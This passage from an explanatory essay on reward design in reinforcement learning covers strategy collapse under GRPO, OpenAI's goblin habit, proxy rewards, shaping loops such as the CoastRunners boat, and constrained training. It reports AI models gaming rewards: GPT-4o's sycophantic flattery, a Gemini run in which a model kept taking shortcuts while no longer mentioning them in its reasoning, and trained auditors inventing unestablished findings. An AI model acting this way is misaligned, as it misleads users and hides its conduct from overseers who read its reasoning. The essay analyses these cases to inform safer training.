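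Variety in the training tasks can have the opposite effect. In the toy model, updates from different environments add up if a habit transfers between them, while a skill that works in only one environment is reinforced only there. A general habit can therefore come to dominate even if it starts out very rare, as long as training covers enough environments, and rarer habits need more of them. The essay calls several of its assumptions unrealistic, including a strict division of rollouts into two types, and proposes testing the model on small language models in which researchers can measure or set each quantity.

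### When equally good methods compete

A behaviour can displace another that gets the same reward if it starts out more common. Suppose a model solves a problem by algebra in 30% of rollouts and by geometry in 10%, always correctly, and gets the answer wrong in the other 60%. All the correct rollouts have the same advantage, but the first of Reflection's equations multiplies the advantage by prevalence, so algebra's log-weight grows three times as fast as geometry's. If training follows that equation until 95% of answers are right, the ratio of algebra to geometry rises from 3:1 to about 11:1, and geometry's share of rollouts falls from 10% to 8%.

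Huang, Xu and Li (2026) argue in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* that this kind of narrowing can eventually destroy accuracy. They wanted to explain why models trained on problems with checkable answers sometimes improve for a long time and then suddenly get much worse. They observed such drops with GRPO, two of its variants (DAPO and GSPO), and versions of GRPO that penalise drift from the starting model.

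They begin by asking how training on one rollout affects another. Let Uᵢ be the gradient of the log-probability of rollout i, the direction in which a change to the network's parameters raises that probability fastest. If training reinforces rollout j with an advantage of Aⱼ and a learning rate of η, the log-probability of rollout i changes by about

ηAⱼ(Uᵢ · Uⱼ)

Reinforcing one rollout also reinforces another when their dot product Uᵢ · Uⱼ is positive, and suppresses it when the dot product is negative. Huang and colleagues define a strategy as a set of rollouts that reinforce each other and respond in nearly the same way to training on any other rollout in the sample. This definition ignores what the rollouts mean, but it agrees fairly well with ordinary ideas of a method. They had the language model DeepSeek-V4-Pro sort correct solutions to maths problems by method, and pairs that used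 the same method reinforced each other much more than other pairs.

Their explanation rests on a conflict between two theorems. By the first, as long as accuracy stays above 0% and below 100%, training will very probably concentrate almost all the probability for a question on one strategy. This happens within a number of updates that is small compared with the number of tokens in a rollout. The second theorem sets a minimum for how many usable strategies a model needs across a test. The minimum is proportional to

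m · N^(P − γ)

where N is the number of test questions, P is the model's accuracy and m is the smallest number of strategies that it had for any question at the start. The number γ measures how often an answer to one question would also be right for another, and it has to be small. Higher accuracy needs more strategies, while training keeps removing them, so the researchers conclude that the model must at some point lose its accuracy.

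The second theorem does not fix the constant of proportionality, so a developer cannot use it to work out how many strategies are too few. The researchers tested it on models with 1.7 to 72 billion parameters, estimating m as four, and all the models satisfied the bound. This is a weak test, because any model would satisfy a low enough bound.

A third theorem concerns the penalty for drifting away from the starting model. With the usual form of this penalty, the best trade-off between reward and penalty multiplies the starting ratio of two strategies' probabilities by e^(Δ/β), where Δ is the gap between their rewards and β is the strength of the penalty. If two strategies start out equally common and their rewards differ by 0.1, the one with the higher reward ends up with 73% of the probability when β is 0.1, and more than 99.99% when β is 0.01. A fixed penalty therefore slows or limits the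 narrowing only if it is strong enough relative to the gap in reward.

The gradients can also be used to compute the Mirrored Entanglement Index, which is meant to warn of a drop in accuracy. The index is about 1 when the rollouts in a group have unrelated gradients and equals the number of rollouts when their gradients are identical. Huang's group set the warning threshold at 1.013. For 16 rollouts with equally large gradients, this corresponds to an average similarity of less than 0.001, where 1 means identical. In their experiments the index passed the threshold before accuracy dropped, but under GRPO it did so early in training, so the warning is little help in predicting when the drop will come.

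One remedy, Mesh Learning, keeps several methods in use. Before training, another language model writes four hints for each problem, each naming a different approach without doing any of the calculations. The model being trained then produces a separate set of rollouts for each hint. A penalty compares how much the log-probability of correct solutions has grown for each approach since training began. If it has grown by 2 for one approach and not at all for the other three, the penalty assigns the first a 71% share and each of the others just under 10%, then pushes all four towards 25%. If all four had grown equally, the penalty would have no effect, so it does not hinder general improvement. After training, the model proposes its own approach without hints.

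On the 2026 AIME competition, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 43.3% with GRPO and 56.7% with Mesh Learning, a difference of four of the 30 problems. Giving GRPO the same hints without the penalty left its score at 43.3%, so the gain did not come from the hints alone. When the model had 128 attempts at each problem, Mesh Learning's lead grew to 32.6 percentage points, or nearly ten problems, as one would expect if it had preserved a wider range of methods.

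The explanation doesn't seem to fully account for the results on GPQA, a multiple-choice science test. With four possible answers, the answer to one question often fits another, so γ is close to 1 and the second theorem doesn't apply. Huang and colleagues accept that the narrowing doesn't necessarily reduce accuracy there. Yet a third model, Phi-4-mini-reasoning, gained most on GPQA, scoring 34.5% with Mesh Learning and 23.0% with the better of two standard methods. Practising several approaches seems to help for reasons other than preventing a collapse.

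### Explaining a change after it has happened

On December 3, 2026, a group led by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, announced a framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. The group also includes researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) examines which training pressures make some traits more common during reinforcement learning. The framework describes those pressures quantitatively, and the group reports testing it on several training pipelines. The main concern is misaligned traits, which conflict with what the developers want. A developer who knows which pressure favours such a trait can change that part of training instead of trying to suppress the trait afterwards.

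Reflection, Huang's group and Apollo Research all treat training as a process that changes how common behaviours are, and all want to replace informal arguments about it with measurements. Reflection forecasts how common a behaviour will become if a grader can already recognise it, while Apollo Research wants to identify what causes a behaviour to become more or less common. Huang and colleagues study strategies that nobody has named in advance, and regard the loss of variety as built into GRPO and similar methods. In Reflection, however, whether a behaviour spreads depends on g, which the designer can alter by changing the reward.

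Reflection and Huang's group also seem to disagree about ties. Reflection expects a behaviour with no advantage to stay at its original prevalence, while the theorem by Huang's group applies when competing strategies earn equal reward. The algebra and geometry example resolves part of the conflict. Both methods have a positive g relative to all the other rollouts, because many of those are wrong, and the more common method benefits more. Once every answer is right, all the advantages are zero and Reflection's equations predict no further change.

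### The goblins in ChatGPT

In *Where the goblins came from* (April 2026), OpenAI describes how a habit of mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors spread through several generations of its models. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%, which did not seem especially alarming at the time. The creatures became more frequent still with GPT-5.4, and Gizmodo's *The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us* quotes complaints that "goblin" was turning up in "almost every conversation".

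ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and one option, "Nerdy", came with an instruction to be playful and to "undercut pretension". Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT. The instruction to be playful could explain some of the difference, but not why mentions increased from one model to the next.

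The investigators then compared reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. This controls for some tasks inviting such metaphors more than others. A reward that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality unintentionally tended to give the creature outputs higher scores. The difference was positive in 76.2% of the datasets they examined. In Reflection's terms, g was usually above zero, although OpenAI does not give its size.

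OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy instruction was present, but during training, mentions increased by nearly the same proportion in samples without the instruction. OpenAI measured both increases and inferred that the habit had transferred from answers with the instruction to answers without it. The similar proportions support this inference. The same network writes all the answers, and if training raises the log-odds of "goblin" by the same amount everywhere, it multiplies low rates by about the same factor. For instance, an increase of 0.7 roughly doubles a rate of 1% or 0.01%. In the Price equation, an increase that spreads from Nerdy training to ordinary answers would count as transmission, because the Nerdy reward did not select among ordinary answers. However, another reward might have favoured the words in both settings, and OpenAI does not report an experiment that trained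 the model without the Nerdy reward.

OpenAI also describes a loop that could carry the habit from one model to the next. Training rewards a playful style, and some of the rewarded answers happen to mention goblins, so the word appears in more rollouts. Developers then reuse some rollouts as examples for supervised fine-tuning, which makes the model more likely to produce the word again. A loop like this would make the habit more common at the start of the next round. In the earlier takeover example, the habit started at 1% of rollouts and needed 1,082 batches to reach half. If it had started at 5%, it would have needed only 249.

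The evidence for the loop is less direct than the evidence about the reward. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". Further investigation identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as similar tics, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate. The search did not measure how much the examples increased the finished model's use of these words. Measuring that would require training a version of the model without them.

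OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March, and mentions of the creatures in GPT-5.4 Thinking fell. The company also removed the reward that favoured them and filtered training data that contained the creature words. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the investigators found the cause, and it used the words more often than GPT-5.4 had, even though it never launched with a Nerdy personality. Employees noticed the mentions of goblins as soon as they began testing the model in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and the company added an instruction to the tool's prompt to prevent such mentions.

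## What happens when one reward measures the wrong thing, or a wanted one is missing?

OpenAI's reward for a playful personality also gave higher scores to answers with unrequested mentions of goblins. Every reward term is partly a proxy for what its designer wants, so a model can usually raise its score in unintended ways. When several terms are combined into one total, a flaw in one also harms the others, because training effort goes into exploiting the flawed term instead of improving the rest.

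### How one flawed term takes effort from the rest

Take the cleaning robot that divides an hour between floors and windows. With equal weights and square-root returns, it spends 30 minutes on each. Suppose a camera scores the floors by how little dirt is visible, and pushing dirt under the rug earns twice as many points as removing it would in the same time. If the robot spends a share x of the hour on the floors, its reward is now proportional to 2√x + √(1 − x), which is highest at

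x = 2² / (2² + 1) = 0.8

The robot hides dirt for 48 minutes and cleans windows for 12. Its window score falls from 0.71 to 0.45, although the designer measures windows correctly. But the total reward rises from 0.71 to 1.12, so the training curve looks better.

Cutting the weight on floors from a half to a third makes the robot spend 30 minutes on windows again, but it still spends the other 30 hiding dirt. Training shifts effort to wherever a little of it adds the most reward. Faking a quality often takes less effort than achieving it, so a flawed reward term tends to be the easiest one to raise.

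### Paying workers for what an employer can measure

Economists met this problem when designing wages. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with a dispute about paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and clear writing, which the tests did not cover. In one case from 1989, a South Carolina teacher gave her students the answers to a statewide test to improve her own performance rating.

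In the model, a worker divides effort between tasks, and more effort on one makes effort on the others more costly. The employer benefits from all the tasks but can base pay only on measured results. When the measurement is exact, the best bonus α for each unit of work on the measured task comes to

α = B₁ − kB₂

Here B₁ and B₂ are the values to the employer of one more unit of measured and unmeasured work, respectively, and k is how much unmeasured work the worker gives up for each extra unit of measured work. If both kinds of work are worth 1 per unit and k is 0.6, the best bonus is 0.4. If the unmeasured work is worth 2 instead, the formula gives −0.2. Teachers could respond to a negative bonus by keeping scores low, so the best practical choice is no bonus. When practice at one task makes the other easier, k is negative and the bonus should exceed B₁.

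The same reasoning suggests that a designer should set a term's weight according to both its own value and its usual effect on qualities no term measures. If a point of brevity is worth 0.3 but usually reduces clarity, which no term measures, by an amount worth 0.2, a weight near 0.1 is more sensible. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) likewise describes reward function design as closely related to the economists' problem.

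Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove a more extreme result about a home builder. The homeowner can measure whether the builder finishes on time, but not courtesy, helpful advice or attention to detail. In their model, effort is fully interchangeable between the measured and unmeasured parts of the job, and the job is worth nothing if the unmeasured part gets no attention. The best contract then pays a fixed wage with no bonus for punctuality, even if the builder doesn't mind financial risk. Any bonus would make an hour spent on punctuality pay more than an hour spent on quality, so the builder would spend every hour on punctuality.

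This proof assumes that the builder will do some work without a bonus and will divide it as the owner asks. Reinforcement learning has no exact counterpart, because a model that gets the same reward for every rollout learns nothing. But a model already trained on good examples starts with some habits, and sometimes the best way to keep them may be to leave competing behaviours unrewarded.

The theory fits how some real jobs are paid. Owners of franchised fast-food restaurants pay at most 10% of sales in royalties and keep the rest, while managers of nearly identical company-owned restaurants typically get no explicit bonus on sales or profit. Holmstrom and Milgrom argue that franchisees have a reason to look after the long-term value of the business, which is hard to measure, because they own it. A manager with a large sales bonus would not have that reason. The comparison doesn't rule out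 other explanations, such as differences between the people who take the two jobs.

### When the reward leaves an objective out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, ask how much harm an incomplete reward can do if a powerful system optimises it. Their argument rests on four assumptions:

1. People care about several attributes of the world, and they prefer more of each.
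2. The attributes draw on a shared, limited resource. Once it is used up, more of one attribute means less of another.
3. The proxy rewards only some of the attributes and never changes.
4. The system keeps optimising until the proxy is as high as it can go.

So if the system settles in a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible level. If one were still above its minimum, the system could lower it slightly, use the freed resource to increase a rewarded attribute, and raise the proxy. The system would then not have settled yet.

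Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a system that recommends online content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The squares of the four scores can add up to at most 100, which represents the limited attention of users. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard, so the designers reward only revenue and engagement quality. Suppose the system starts with low scores on these two and high scores on the others:

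| Stage | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Best for people | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Later | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| Proxy at its highest | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

Optimising the proxy raises the true total at first, because the neglected scores were the low ones. After the second row, each gain in the proxy lowers the true total. The last step has the worst trade-off, raising the proxy by only 1% and lowering the true total by 12%. The proxy rises throughout, so a designer who saw only the proxy would miss the decline.

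In this example, the harm stops when diversity and well-being reach zero because, with squared scores, pushing them lower would not free any more attention. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem covers cases where lowering omitted attributes always allows further gains on the proxy. It gives conditions under which optimising any fixed, incomplete proxy eventually makes people worse off than any given level. Roughly, moving the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or bad, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. The first condition holds, for example, when each attribute brings less and less benefit for the resource it uses.

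The third assumption fails most clearly in practice. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell observe that designers constantly revise their objectives, and they prove that revision can help. The designer checks the system at intervals and each time rewards the attributes that currently bring the most benefit per unit of resource. In the table, these are revenue and engagement quality at the start. At the second row, all four attributes bring equal benefit per unit, so the designer would stop. The proof requires that the system never reduces an omitted attribute without gaining something in return, and that it changes the world only a little between checks. If the system may reduce omitted attributes for no gain, the only safe choice in the worst case is to switch it off immediately.

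Revising the proxy also takes more knowledge than setting it once. The designer has to notice that well-being has dropped, but she left it out of the proxy because it was hard to measure. Another proposed remedy, a system that leaves every unrewarded attribute unchanged, faces a similar difficulty because the attributes to protect are presumably numerous and partly unknown.

The other assumptions are also too strong for most training runs. Developers stop training long before a proxy reaches its maximum, and a penalty for drifting from the starting model limits how far training can change it. The resource may not be scarce either. If a chatbot pads its answers, cutting the padding can make them both shorter and clearer, and brevity conflicts with clarity only once the padding is gone.

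### A loop that earns more than the goal

Designers often add small rewards for progress, a practice called reward shaping, because an agent that earns nothing until it reaches a distant goal may never get there. Reward shaping creates a flaw if the agent can collect the progress reward repeatedly.

*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of university lecture slides, gives the example of a bicycle on a short road. Each move along the road loses the rider 1 point, and the final move to the goal earns 100. A rider starting at the far end makes three moves and then the final one, for a total of 97. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 points for each move towards the goal. Each of the first three moves now earns a net 2 points, so the direct ride totals 3 × 2 + 100 = 106.

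But a move forwards now earns 2 points and a move back loses 1, so each round trip earns 1 point. A rider who makes one round trip before heading for the goal earns 107, and one who makes ten earns 116. The rider always has a reason to make another before finishing. Raising the reward at the goal doesn't help, because the rider can still collect it later.

Discounting can make finishing worthwhile again, because a reward n moves away counts for only γⁿ of its value. At γ = 0.99, riding straight to the goal is worth about 103, while going back and forth forever is worth about 51. At γ = 0.999, the direct ride is worth about 106 and the loop about 501. The best policy switches from the direct ride to the loop when γ rises above about 0.995, and designers often choose γ for reasons unrelated to loops.

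Klassen took the example from a real experiment. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a simulated cyclist to balance and ride to a goal. At first they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The cyclist rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. It earned reward on the half of each circle that took it towards the goal and lost none on the other half.

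The best-known loop comes from the boat-racing computer game CoastRunners. People understand the aim as finishing the race quickly, preferably ahead of the others, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route rather than for progress around the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) reports that the company trained an agent on the score, assuming it would reflect the aim of finishing. The agent instead found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each pass to hit them just after they reappeared. The boat kept catching fire, hitting other boats and going the wrong way, but it scored on average 20% more than human players, and more than was possible by completing the course in the normal way.

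The agent had therefore found a better strategy by the only measure it had, rather than getting stuck in a poor one, and a stronger learning method would have found it sooner. OpenAI suggested learning from demonstrations as one remedy, since nearly all human players try to finish the race.

### Progress rewards that cancel around a loop

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to reward progress without creating such loops. The designer gives each situation s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which might express how close it is to the goal. Moving from s to s′ then earns an extra reward of

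F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Without discounting, γ is 1 and the extra reward is simply the rise in potential. A move that gains potential earns a bonus, and a move that loses it costs the same amount. On a loop through the situations a, b and c, the extra rewards add up to

[Φ(b) − Φ(a)] + [Φ(c) − Φ(b)] + [Φ(a) − Φ(c)] = 0

Each potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so a loop of any length earns nothing extra. In Klassen's example, the potentials along the road are 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the goal also has a potential of 9. Every ride from the far end to the goal then gains exactly 9 points, however it gets there:

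| Ride | Original reward | With 3 points per forward move | With potentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | 97 | 106 | 106 |
| One round trip first | 95 | 107 | 104 |
| Ten round trips first | 77 | 116 | 86 |

The potentials leave the differences between rides exactly as they were. With discounting, the extra rewards on a path from s₀ to sₙ add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

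The potentials in between cancel again. As the path gets longer, γⁿ shrinks towards zero, and only −Φ(s₀) remains if the potentials are bounded. That amount depends only on where the agent starts, so it changes every policy's return equally and cannot change which policy is best.

Ng and colleagues also proved that any other change to the reward, apart from rescaling it, may make a worse policy optimal unless the designer knows more about the task. They traced some well-known failures of shaping to extra rewards that were not differences in potential. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* shows that a learner that estimates the value of each action would make exactly the same updates without the extra reward if it started with the potentials added to its estimates. The potential therefore works like a first guess about which situations are promising,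 rather than a change to the goal.

*Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Mannion, Devlin and Mason, 2017) studies the same question for vector rewards. If the objectives are combined in a weighted sum and the designer gives each term its own potential Φₖ, the total has the potential w₁Φ₁ + … + wₙΦₙ, and the shaping terms still cancel.

This guarantee does not help with most terms in a multi-objective reward, such as penalties on long answers or jerky movements, because those terms are meant to change the best policy. Shaping by potentials can only help a learner find an optimum that the other rewards already define. It would not even speed up the usual form of GRPO, because if every finished answer has the same potential, all rollouts of a prompt receive the same extra reward and their advantages do not change.

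The boat race shows the same limit. DeepMind (2020) attributes that failure to a shaping reward that was not based on potentials and so changed the optimal policy. If potentials for progress around the course had replaced the reward for hitting targets, circling in the lagoon would have earned nothing. But according to OpenAI, the score was the stand-in for winning. With potentials alone, every route would have earned the same, so someone would still have had to add a reward for finishing.

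*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a study of a running humanoid robot, notes that most successful robotics projects have used bonuses that are simpler than potential-based ones but can change the best policy. A designer who watches the robot can usually see it going in circles and change the bonus, but nobody can inspect a chatbot's answers to millions of people that way.

### The update that made ChatGPT flatter its users

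On Thursday, April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update that made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update reached everyone on Friday. By Sunday, OpenAI had recognised the problem. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

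OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the training as reinforcement learning with many reward signals, such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and changed how the model handled memory and newer data. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings probably made the sycophancy worse, because people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them.

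This could happen without anyone lowering the weight on the primary signal. Suppose a flattering answer scores 0.3 less than a frank one on the original rewards and 0.8 more on a new ratings term. If w is the weight on ratings, flattery changes the total by 0.8w − 0.3. Training discourages flattery when w is below 0.375. Above that, flattery has a positive selective advantage, in the terms Reflection used for Beam, and starts to spread through the rollouts.

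The same arithmetic explains how changes that look harmless one at a time can cause trouble together. If each of three changes raises the relative score of flattering answers by 0.15, any one of them alone still leaves those answers 0.15 behind, but all three together put them 0.15 ahead. OpenAI reports that each of its changes had looked beneficial individually, and that it usually tests many such changes separately before combining them.

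OpenAI's checks before release did not catch the problem. Its standard tests of behaviour generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. A small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because of the positive user results, a decision it later called wrong. The user trial measured thumbs-up ratings, preferences between answers and how much people used the model. A model that has learned to please people who give thumbs-up ratings will probably do well on these measures, so the trial was a poor test for sycophancy.

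OpenAI presents its explanation as an early assessment. It gives no weights and does not report retraining the model without the ratings signal, so it is uncertain how much of the shift came from ratings. In its first statement, which the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) reproduces, OpenAI blamed having "focused too much on short-term feedback". In some cases, the model's memory of earlier conversations also made sycophancy worse. The episode was milder than the case Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume because the proxy was not fixed. People noticed the missing quality, and OpenAI reversed the change within days.

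### Penalties that a model can meet by keeping quiet

A penalty is a reward term with a negative weight, and a model can also reduce it in the wrong way. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. The shortcuts were a form of reward hacking, or earning a high score without doing the task as intended.

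Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyses the effect, with figures quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). During training, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that indicate hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled.

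A simple calculation shows why the penalty had this effect. Suppose a shortcut always earns the full reward of 1, an honest attempt succeeds 30% of the time, and the penalty for mentioning a shortcut is 0.5:

| Behaviour | Task reward | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut, mentioned in the reasoning | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Honest attempt | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Shortcut, not mentioned | 1 | 0 | 1 |

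Raising the penalty to 2 puts the honest attempt ahead of the open shortcut, but the silent shortcut still has the highest total. No weight on this penalty can change that, because it never applies to a silent shortcut. The model can avoid the penalty by changing a few words, but it would lose 0.7 points of task reward by giving up the shortcut.

In a comparable run after Google had hidden the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model's silence about shortcuts. It is weaker evidence about what caused the rise in shortcuts, which might have happened without any penalty as the model got better at earning reward. The run was also small and not part of any production model. Still, when a model stops mentioning its shortcuts, a developer who reads its reasoning to find them loses that source of information,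 and the falling count of suspicious words would look like an improvement.

### Training a model to investigate other models

A reward for claims has the same weakness as a penalty for admissions, because a model can make a claim without doing the work behind it. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, encountered this problem at Anthropic when they set out to train a language model as an auditor that questions another model to check for harmful or unintended habits.

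The researchers first tried two pointwise rewards, which score each investigation by itself. One measured how concerning the findings were when the auditor examined ordinary production models. The other was a pass-or-fail reward for audits of models whose instructions contained a hidden behaviour the researchers had planted. The auditors learned to exploit both rewards by producing alarming findings or describing conclusions they had not established. Auditors trained on the pass-or-fail reward questioned models aggressively and manipulatively, while those trained on the score for concerning findings pressed models for confessions or failed at the task.

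Rosu and Wang then switched to a pairwise reward, in which a judge compares two investigations of the same model in the same scenario. This held up better. The comparison may make it easier to tell evidence from confident narration, because one transcript shows what the other could have established.

An auditor also has to recognise when a model has nothing to hide, and a training set in which every model has a planted behaviour contains no examples of that. Rosu and Wang found that they had to mix in harmless models to keep false alarms rare, and in their best setup these made up half of each training batch. This supplied the missing objective by changing the tasks, without adding a reward term.

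With that mixture, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for the larger Claude Opus 4.6. It scored 99.6 for avoiding false alarms. It increasingly ran controlled experiments, varying the framing of a question and comparing the answers. The skill also carried over to harder cases, where the hidden behaviour came from fine-tuning and the auditor used different software.

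The realism of the investigations rose from 4.6 to 14.0, slightly above Opus 4.6's 13.1, although no separate reward encouraged it. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, an attribute omitted from the reward falls because it uses resources that could go to a rewarded one. Realism may have competed little with the rewarded attribute here, since a natural conversation can also be a better way to find out how a model behaves.

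## Can limits and priorities do what weights cannot?

A weight sets how much of one quality makes up for a loss of another, and few designers know the right amount. They more often know what level they will accept, such as a maximum share of harmful answers. A constraint lets them state that level directly, and a priority lets them put one objective ahead of another, however much the other loses.

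### A weight that adjusts itself

Constrained reinforcement learning looks for the policy π with the highest average reward R(π) among the policies that keep an average cost C(π) within a limit d:

maximise R(π) while C(π) ≤ d

The usual approach turns this into a single expression called the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = R(π) − λ(C(π) − d)

The Lagrange multiplier λ, which is never negative, acts as the weight on the cost. Training changes the policy to raise L, while a second procedure changes λ to lower L. If the policy breaks the limit, the bracket is positive, and raising λ lowers L without bound. If the policy keeps the limit with room to spare, the bracket is negative, and L is lowest at λ = 0, where it equals R. A policy that does best against the worst possible λ therefore keeps the limit and earns as much reward as the limit allows.

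For any fixed policy, as *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, the best λ jumps from zero to its maximum as the cost crosses the limit. Such jumps would disrupt training, so the standard method takes small steps. The slope of L with respect to λ is −(C − d), and a step of size η against that slope gives

λ ← max(0, λ + η(C − d))

Suppose a model is trained on dangerous requests. Complying earns 3 points for helpfulness and counts as 1 unit of harm, while refusing earns 1 point and does no harm. With harm weighted by λ, complying scores 2 − λ points more than refusing. The designer accepts harmful answers to at most 10% of these requests, so d is 0.1. She sets η to 2 and starts λ at 1.5.

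| Step | Harmful answers | λ before | Change, 2(C − 0.1) | λ after | Lead of complying over refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 1.5 | +0.6 | 2.1 | −0.1 |
| 2 | 25% | 2.1 | +0.3 | 2.4 | −0.4 |
| 3 | 5% | 2.4 | −0.1 | 2.3 | −0.3 |

At first complying scores higher than refusing, and with a fixed weight of 1.5 it would have stayed that way. After two steps over the limit, λ is high enough that refusing scores higher. The third step is within the limit, so λ starts to fall. Four more steps at 5% would bring it down to 1.9, and complying would score higher again.

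### Is this still a weighted sum?

At any moment the policy is maximising a weighted sum, and the Lagrange multiplier λ is one of the weights. *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives its reward from a Lagrangian but keeps the multipliers fixed, and acknowledges that this amounts to reward shaping and does not solve a constrained problem. Constrained optimisation differs from fixed weights in what the designer has to know.

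Suppose the cleaning robot must again divide its hour between floors and windows, but now has to score at least 0.4 on the windows. With constant returns, the best policy spends 24 minutes on the windows and 36 on the floors, a split that no weight reliably produces. With square-root returns, the robot meets the same requirement in 9.6 minutes, and a weighted sum would need a weight of about 0.70 on floors to produce that split. The requirement is the same in both cases, but the right weight depends on returns that the designer may not know.

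A limit is also easier than a weight for other people to understand. *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* (2026) tries weights of 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3 and 10 on ethical behaviour for its weighted-sum agents, and limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 violations per episode for its constrained agents. Someone who has never seen the reward function can have an opinion about two violations per episode, but hardly about a weight of 3. In robotics, *Constraints as Rewards* (2025) sets the ordinary reward to zero, describes the whole task as constraints, and uses the multipliers to balance them.

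The objection is stronger when the front has a dent. Suppose the delivery robot can race, creep or drive at a moderate pace, with scores for speed and parcel condition of (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4). If the parcels must average at least 4 for condition, a designer might expect the moderate pace. With a multiplier λ, the Lagrangian totals are 10 − 4λ for racing, 6λ for creeping and 4 for the moderate pace. Racing has the highest total when λ is below 1 and creeping does when λ is above 1, so the moderate pace is never chosen. Instead, λ moves back and forth around 1 and the robot alternates between racing and creeping, racing about 60% of the time. Its average score is (6, 4), which meets the requirement and is faster than the moderate pace, but each parcel scores either 0 or 10 for condition, never the 4 the designer had in mind.

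Fixing λ at 1 would not help, because racing, creeping and every mixture of the two then have the same total. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) likewise warn that training with the multipliers fixed at their ideal values may not reach the constrained solution. They add that the usual guarantees cover only the average of all the policies produced during training, whereas developers normally release the last one. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) gives a proof for the last policy, using a modified update.

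### Overshoot, delay and impossible limits

In the example, λ kept rising after step 2 although harmful answers had already dropped from 40% to 25%. The update adds up past violations, so λ stops rising only when the cost reaches the limit. By then the penalty is stronger than it needs to be, and the cost falls too far. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) identifies this update as a form of what engineers call integral control, which tends to oscillate when poorly tuned. In one of the paper's simulated robots, the cost and λ oscillated throughout training, a quarter of a cycle apart. Proofs that the method converges assume that λ changes more slowly than the policy, so the policy may break the limit many times before the penalty takes full effect.

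Their remedy adds two terms from control engineering. The proportional term responds to the current violation, and the derivative term to how fast the cost is changing. With a proportional term of strength 2, the three measurements in the table would give weights of 2.7, 2.7 and 2.2 instead of 2.1, 2.4 and 2.3. The penalty rises immediately and eases as soon as the policy meets the limit. The change damped the oscillations and gave the best results at the time on Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks with hazards.

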